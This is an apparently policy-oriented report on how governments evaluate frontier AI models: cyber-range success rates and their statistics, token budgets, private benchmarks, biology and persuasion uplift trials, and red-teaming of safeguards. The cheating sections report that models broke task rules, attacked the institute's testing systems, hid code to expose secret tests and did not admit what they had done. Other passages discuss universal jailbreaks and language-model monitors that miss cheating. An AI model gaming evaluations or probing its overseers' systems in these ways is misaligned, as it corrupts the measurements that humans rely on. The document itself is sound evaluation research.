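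Neither figure shows how the model succeeded or failed. The UK AISI paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they do something disruptive or misreport their progress. Agent tests also depend on other software, and a bug in that software can make a capable model fail. Testers therefore read the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, before they trust a score.

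### Results on "The Last Ones"

In the April 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

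By the summer the best closed models were completing the range in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. An open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, had also done it once. These later figures come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI was CAISSI's name at the time.)

| Model | When reported | Completed the range | 95% interval for the true rate |
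|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Best closed model by then | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

### What ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table come from the standard calculation for repeated yes-or-no trials. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times out of ten in about one test in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. Any rate between the two is reasonably compatible with 3 successes out of 10. A model with a true rate of 31% would fail all ten attempts in about one test in 40, so ten failures do not show that a model is incapable of the attack.

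Some of the older models had even fewer attempts. UK AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 only five times with the full budget, and failing all five is compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%.

Small gaps between models are also weak evidence that one is better. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview were equally good and had three successes in total over 20 attempts, all three would go to the same model about 21% of the time by chance. The rise from 3 to 6 between the two Mythos checkpoints is even weaker evidence, since equally good models with nine successes in total would differ by at least that much 37% of the time. A gap of seven to one is stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

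The completion counts alone don't prove that Mythos Preview was ahead of its predecessor, but other evidence makes a real improvement likely. Step counts are more informative, because a model that fails at step 31 has done much better than one that fails at step 4. The newer checkpoint also completed a range that the earlier one could not.

More attempts would narrow the intervals. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be about 21% to 40%. A full run on the range cost UK AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. That is not much for a government, though newer models may cost more. Checking 100 transcripts before a release date is probably the bigger obstacle. UK AISI has since published optstop, a tool that runs more attempts where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are stable.

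But a hundred attempts on one network would still test the model only on that network. Companies' systems differ, and a model may happen to be good at exploiting the particular weaknesses that the designers put into "The Last Ones". The table's intervals don't include this uncertainty. To reduce it, testers would have to build more ranges, which takes much more work than repeating a run.

### The computing budget

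No model that UK AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the institute had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded only failures, and an official might have concluded that AI could not yet take over a company network.

UK AISI and Irregular, a private firm that tests models for hacking ability, used their own private tasks to study how success rates change with the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This helps testers predict results at somewhat larger budgets, but each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last.

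Attempts at these budgets were fairly cheap, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular suggests reporting the *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt cost $85 and three in ten succeeded, for example, the cost per success would be about $283. The cost per success is high at small budgets, because almost no attempts succeed, and falls as the budget grows. Beyond some point it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

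Time horizons depend heavily on the token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours of work for a human, so the 14-hour figure seems to be an extrapolation. For another recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

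The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the institute estimated in February 2026 that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper when the limit is 50 million. A government that tested every new model at the old limit would therefore underestimate progress.

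Testers still keep the small limit because it makes results comparable with those of older models and because the suite is too easy without it. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. When nearly every attempt succeeds, testers can't tell how long a task would have to be before the model starts to fail.

More computing does not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five public benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones, five times per task and under two sets of conditions. They compared each model's score at the larger budget with its score at the top of the usual range:

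| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
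| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The budget still matters for software, even though the gains there are small. UK AISI found that moving from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, and some published TerminalBench tests stop at under a million. The gains are small because the usual budgets in the table are already large enough to capture most of that improvement. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off before reaching the usual budget. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can by running code or trying out an attack.

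Feedback also affects the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it didn't. The hacking tests give the model feedback when it succeeds. That seems fair, because a real attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. But the same feedback in a test of medical advice would overstate the model's ability, because in real use nobody tells it whether its answers are right.

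Some evidence suggests that 100 million tokens is enough for "The Last Ones". McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos checkpoint's average progress levelled off within that budget, whereas the April version was still improving at the limit. However, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens for three of the five models they compared.

The right budget depends on which attacker a government is concerned about. Results at small budgets show what a petty criminal could do cheaply, and results at very large ones show what a hostile state could do. UK AISI therefore wants testers to publish results across the full range of budgets instead of a single score. It is also trying to work out the smallest budget that gives a reliable result, and whether short, small-budget runs can predict the results of large-budget ones.

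### Cheating

Models can also score too high by cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and that every model it checked had at some point tried to reach the flag by breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists common methods, such as searching the web for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

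One task was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly. In response, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the analysis covered five models and found a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rate did not rise consistently with capability, and the institute suspects it depends largely on how a developer trains its models.

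These are attempts, and most of them may not have produced a false success. The best government figures on successful cheating are American. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test records in 2025 and found that models had solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of records on Cybench, the public set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used. The figure was 4.8% on CVE-Bench, an internal benchmark, where models crashed the target server by flooding it with requests instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the automatic scoring counted that as a success.

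UK AISI looks for cheating by having another language model read the record of each attempt. This monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds. When asked, the tested models did not reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The institute also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated one.

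METR had more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In its evaluation METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. Sol hid code in its interim answers to reveal a task's secret tests, for example, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, in three ways:

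| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This avoids crediting a model with a skill it did not show, but it may underrate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts instead left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than a year of continuous work.

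METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, but it relied for this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. An evaluation that was meant to be independent thus ended up resting partly on the company's own numbers. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

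Cheating is harder to define in hacking tests than in programming tests, because hacking itself involves breaking rules. A model that escapes from its test environment to steal the flag has failed the task but shown an alarming ability. Testers should report both facts, which they can't do with a single pass rate.

### Keeping the tests private

A model can cheat on a public test just by searching the web for the answers. Hamin and Edelman found models using the internet to look up flags and walkthroughs for Cybench puzzles. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the transcript might show nothing suspicious. UK AISI wants models to have internet access during tests, so it has a particular reason to keep its tasks secret.

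The AI Office's contractors are building private tests for the Commission, but the office has not published any results. In the US, Scale AI, which builds tests for government and business, began a partnership with CAISI in February 2025. They have developed a chemistry test called DualChem, and the government chose the subject.

DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and planning syntheses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's questions could come from a chemist doing legitimate work or someone planning a poisoning. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%.

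The 67% score is hard to interpret because FedScoop does not report how a human chemist scored on the same questions. Scale also hopes to learn how much a model would help a novice, but it can't learn that from a score for correct answers without a trial in which novices use the model.

Scale's researchers did not find the pattern of refusals they expected, in which models would refuse questions with high risk and little benefit and answer those with low risk and high benefit. The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts, and even when they recognised a possible harmful use, they usually answered.

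Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that a good test has to be one the models have never seen before. But when test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in them, and a developer can't easily contest a bad result. Governments could reduce the problem by publishing a few sample tasks, releasing old tasks once they are retired, and having a second agency check the rest in private.

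### Comparing models: Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Moonshot had launched it on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The agencies published their assessment on 23 July. The timing was useful because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released the weights.

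On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The agencies also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the test's most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine, for any of the 41 flaws, while the top models achieved it for 20 on average.

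K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison covers only ability. The publicly sold versions of those models would have been less helpful to an attacker.

The agencies also placed K3 on a general scale of hacking ability. Their method, adapted from the statistics of school exams, uses the pattern of successes to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, raising a 50% chance to 91%. K3's position has an especially wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone, as Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited what the agencies could run.

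Automated tests are best at comparisons like these, because many of the errors that make an absolute score unreliable, such as a small token budget or a basic agent program, affect all the models. UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 tasks at 2.5 million tokens and found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Opus 4.6 was also the closest match when the institute used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 performed more like Opus 4.5, so UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

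The same tests are good at showing change over time. AISI reported in December 2025 that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023. Disputes over scoring could not plausibly account for an increase that large. But the increase is an average, and newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

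### Joint exercises and agreed practice

Two governments can compare results only if they test the same way. The US AISI (2024) report on the American and British institutes' joint test of o1 has separate sections on agent design, number of attempts, cost, uncertainty and transcript review.

A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has also run joint exercises. According to the AI Security Institute's summaries, one in July 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. In February 2026 the network set out where its members agreed and which questions they considered open. It met again in Seoul that July to continue work on best practice, so its common method is still unfinished.

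The most useful test conditions to standardise would be those that can change a result several-fold. UK AISI says it is sharing its work on computing budgets with international partners. Hamin and Edelman suggest setting rules for what an agent may and may not do in each benchmark, and stating them clearly in the model's instructions. If one institute allowed internet access and another didn't, they could correctly report very different scores for the same model.

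### Undefended and defended targets

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a real company. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its designers made sure that a route to the end exists, and the model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get.

Irregular has tried to get closer to real conditions with FrontierCyber, which gives models a goal to achieve on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved more of these challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and that it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. On Irregular's simulated attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%. A regulator who saw only the simulation results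 would overestimate what Astra can do to a well-built system.

Real software still differs from a defended organisation, where people notice an intruder and respond. UK AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, partly because undefended ranges are becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. It also plans to track how AI-assisted security tests perform on real systems.

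## Trials with human participants

An automated test measures what a model can do on its own. Anyone who wanted its help with a biological weapon would still have to ask the right questions, spot its mistakes and do the laboratory work themselves.

People who use a model can fail to draw out much of its ability. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, beginners with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. Those models may be better than the ones the beginners had, which would explain part of the gap. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the study that tested the beginners, also found that they often did worse than the models would have done alone.

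### How a trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign access to AI, because people who choose to use it a lot may differ from those who don't. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that novices in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. The model may have helped them, or the most determined novices may have both asked more questions and done better work. Random assignment tends to spread determined people evenly across both groups.

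The comparison group keeps ordinary internet access, because otherwise researchers would credit AI with what people could have found through a search engine. The task has to be a harmless substitute that requires similar skills to the dangerous one. Researchers also have to state in advance which outcome they will judge the trial by, because a team that measures five outcomes and then picks one can usually find something that looks like an effect.

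There is no settled standard for such trials, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes one.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 participants could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in.

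The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks from late June 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They knew what they had to produce, but had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. Two couriers, who had no part in the analysis, collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together.

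The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. These tasks represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that causes no disease and can't reproduce on its own.

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks. The rates for each task come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

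| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| *All three core tasks* | *5.2%* | *6.6%* |

Only nine participants succeeded in total, so one or two lucky people could have reversed the main result. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

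The team chose the number of participants expecting about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. Given the interval, an effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely for these people and models. A doubling is well within the interval, though, and in a risk model, doubling an attacker's chance of success doubles the expected harm. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, although other versions of the calculation gave similar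 results.

The evidence of a benefit is strongest for growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner, and among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But the team tested four tasks separately without correcting for this. If AI were useless and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one of the four looked significant. More persuasively, when the team split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results all come from the same people, so they are far from independent, but they suggest that AI helped people get further even when they didn't finish.

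AI developers benefit from a finding that their models give little help, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its main measure before the trial began, which left little room to bias the result. In one late change, the team lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success, but it did so before learning which participants had access to AI.

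### Smaller studies and written tasks

Earlier biology trials were mostly smaller or took place on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several. OpenAI's 2024 study, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory study had eight participants and found no uplift. In another 2025 study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein fragment. The five with AI seemed to do somewhat better, but groups of five were too small to show any plausible effect clearly.

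Studies of written work have found much larger effects. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute doesn't give the number of participants for this result, but the interval makes chance an unlikely explanation. Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group succeeded, which is 2.7 times the rate.

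The institute also says that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. It published no success rates or comparison group with that claim, so readers can't tell how many novices would have succeeded without one.

*LLM Novice Uplift* had 57 participants. Ten people without scientific training answered biology questions over two months, and 47 with technical backgrounds mostly did one long computing task each. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but their accuracy could still be low, as with their 28% score on the virology test.

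Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest thing to one is a study in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which 33 biologists with doctorates planned dangerous work on paper. They scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 without, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

### Hacking and persuasion

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of hacking that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of its 157 participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and RAND reports limited evidence of uplift. This result may be a poor guide to the current danger, because by April 2026 Mythos Preview could carry out an entire simulated attack by itself, and a person might only need to give it a target. Trials with people are more useful for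 biology, where somebody still has to do the physical work.

Persuasion is easier to study than either, because researchers can recruit thousands of people for short conversations and ask for their views before and after. In December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published a study in *Science* of political persuasion by conversational AI.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint whose authors include UK AISI researchers, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were still more persuasive when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000.

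The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying more information, faster. After practising against the AI and reviewing what it would have said, the experts could match a version limited to human speed and length. This evidence is much stronger than anything available for biology, at least for conversations in text. But it compares AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't directly measure how much a political campaign would gain from using AI alongside its own staff.

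### Why good scores did not become good laboratory work

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the laboratory trial's organisers. But in the trial, people who had o3 for eight weeks did no better on the main measure than people with a search engine.

*LLM Novice Uplift* used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which were also available in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. Models of the same generation helped a great deal with questions on a screen and much less with laboratory work, so their age alone can't explain the difference. The small number of participants doesn't fully explain it either, because an effect as large as 4.16 would be well outside the laboratory trial's interval for a typical task.

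The results for individual tasks don't fit very well with many people's conclusion that the obstacle was physical skill, which they said nobody can learn from text. People with AI had their clearest advantage in growing cells, which requires sterile technique and the ability to see whether the cells are healthy. They had no advantage in assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces at a computer. The physical-skill explanation does have some support, since participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

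Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that the models had often given bad advice. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA fragments, but many of them had requested both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and a workable method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted as ready to begin.

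So some of the apparent clumsiness was bad planning. The 41% may be too high, since people who chose the right fragments were probably more capable in general. Rodriguez and colleagues also don't give the same breakdown for the internet group, so readers can't tell whether the models' advice was worse than what people found for themselves. SecureBio, where some of the work was done, wrote the virology test whose relevance the trial had put in doubt.

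The participants' skill at using AI probably mattered too. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a model can sometimes identify a problem from a photograph. But unlike in UK AISI's studies, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. More practice with AI may not help much if a beginner can't tell a good answer from a plausible mistake.

The most likely explanation seems to be that mid-2025 models made errors that an expert would have caught and a beginner didn't. If so, better models could provide much more uplift to people whose practical skills are no better. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only basic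 laboratory skills anyway, so governments shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience for protection.

The physical work is still difficult, though. Fewer than one in five people in either group produced the virus, which is easier to make than influenza. Repeating the trial with newer models could help distinguish between the explanations. If many more people assembled the DNA but few produced the virus, hands-on skill would look like the main remaining obstacle.

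### Cost, time and ethics

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. Its cost falls between those of two biology benchmarks, which the METR post estimates at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding the money is therefore easier than finding people who can run a laboratory full of beginners safely and keep the groups separate.

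Time is a bigger problem. Four frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the trial. The organisers added GPT-5 about three-quarters of the way through and another new model in the last week, which few participants can have used much. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Mythos Preview followed within two months. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Even the 30 days that the American scheme allows would end just over halfway through a trial of this length.

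Ethical limits also restrict what a trial can show. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved this one, and safety officers watched the participants. The organisers designed the tasks so that their products could not be combined into anything dangerous. That was clearly right, but it meant that nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or use one task's product in the next. Trials with trained scientists working on new weapon designs would raise greater concerns and require a way to judge success at something nobody has done before. Trained scientists may be the first people AI makes dangerous, and a trial with beginners can't rule that out.

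The METR post proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker automated tests still predict what people can do. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the laboratory and participants are in place. The proposal works best for models that a company still controls, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial gives worrying results. The proposal would not have helped with Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could download within days of its launch.

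Smaller trials would be quicker, but they need careful design. Active Site notes that differences are easier to detect when about half of the participants succeed. A short trial in which participants grow cells, or one that records every step, could therefore be more informative than another long trial in which almost everybody fails. But such a trial would provide weaker evidence about whether anyone could complete the whole process.

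Another option is a proxy task, a quick test of the model that predicts how much it will help people. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of old and new models' advice on the same cloning problem is a promising start. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) proposes a more general set of 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw results from routine experiments. But researchers can't know whether a higher score on either means more uplift until they have compared scores with results from human trials for several generations of models. For laboratory biology they have one large trial, and its estimate is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling.

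People who forecast such risks take the trial seriously. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026). Before seeing the results, respondents gave a median forecast that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters expected 16%, which was closer to the result than the virologists' 40%. After learning the result, those who replied again lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if 25% of participants in a later trial succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it.

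The same forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that this could be too low, and a government could check by repeating the trial for a few million dollars. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A repeat at the same cost as the original trial would take less than 2% of that budget.

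## Adversarial testing of safeguards

The beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models without filters. A real attacker would usually have to get past both filters and the model's trained refusals. Governments pay skilled people to attempt this so they can learn how hard it is.

The testers mainly look for a *universal jailbreak*, one method that gets a model to answer nearly all harmful requests in a domain. Someone planning a biological attack might need answers to hundreds of questions, and finding a new jailbreak for each would take far too long.

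By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Testers therefore learn more by measuring how much skill and time an attack takes than by recording only whether the safeguards failed.

Two official documents describe how to test safeguards. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends a procedure to developers. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary US guidelines, includes a section on attacking safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, gives a full example that follows an imaginary company from the first attack to the decision to release.

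### What the safeguards have to prevent

A company's usage policy might say that users may not carry out cyberattacks with its model. The AI Security Institute asks the company to turn this rule into a testable requirement that its safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks. The company should also say which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop and what it assumes about them. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the attacker is a lone beginner with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Safeguards that stop this person might not delay a state laboratory for long, so it is unclear what a company's safeguards achieve unless it specifies the attacker.

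The company then lists its safeguards. Some, such as refusals and filters, stop users from getting harmful help from the model. Others, such as identity checks, keep dangerous people from using it at all. The institute also counts measures that keep the other safeguards working, since a filter may become useless once someone publishes a way around it.

The imaginary company has all of these. It trains the model to refuse, filters questions and answers, checks users' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a beginner could afford. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the filters on newly discovered attacks.

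AI companies also combine safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this approach "defence-in-depth". If refusals and filters each miss 10% of attacks, and miss them independently, only 1% get past both. But a disguise that gets a request past the model's refusals may also get it past the filter, so the true figure could be close to 10%. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system as well as its parts.

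### Who attacks, and with what

Experts in the relevant type of harm write requests that cover the steps an attacker would need help with, and the red team tries to get the model to fulfil them. In Clymer and colleagues' example, team members can reword the requests, split them up, and start with the easiest. This gives them more freedom than a real attacker has, because an attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

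The red team should be better at getting past safeguards than the attackers it represents. NIST recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker, and making the task easier if the team falls short. For instance, a company that can't pay testers for six months could give them more access to the model or divide a complex task into smaller ones. The testers should also know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker could find out. If the company plans to publish a description of its filters at launch, the testers need that description beforehand.

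Financial incentives matter because looking for jailbreaks involves a lot of failure, and people get bored. The imaginary company pays its contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. It also runs a public bounty programme that pays only for results. Contractors may not own shares in the company, because a tester who gains from a launch has a reason not to look hard for problems that would delay it.

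Testers also need legal protection, because their job requires them to do things the terms of service forbid. NIST suggests that companies waive those terms, and any legal liability, for testers.

### Grading the answers

The simplest score is the share of requests that the model refuses, but an answer that isn't a refusal can still contain advice that doesn't work. Some jailbreaks may also make the model's answers worse. The imaginary company therefore grades each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. This grading requires access to the model without safeguards, which is another reason for testers to ask for it.

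A real attacker often can't tell whether an answer is right, and may lose weeks by acting on a wrong one. The most realistic test would keep the correct answers from the testers and penalise them for every wrong submission. Clymer and colleagues choose an easier version in which testers can submit an answer every five minutes, see its score, and try again without penalty. Anthropic had used much the same rule in a bounty programme. The rule makes attackers look more capable than they are, which is safer than underestimating them.

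Each tester's result is a curve relating hours of effort to the number of requests fulfilled. Account bans complicate the measurement, since a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time attacking. The imaginary company therefore lets testers continue after an offence that would have got them banned, and adds to their hours the time needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. For example, if an attack took 6 hours and would have led to three bans, and each new account would take 5 hours to get, the company would record 21 hours.

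### From hours to harm

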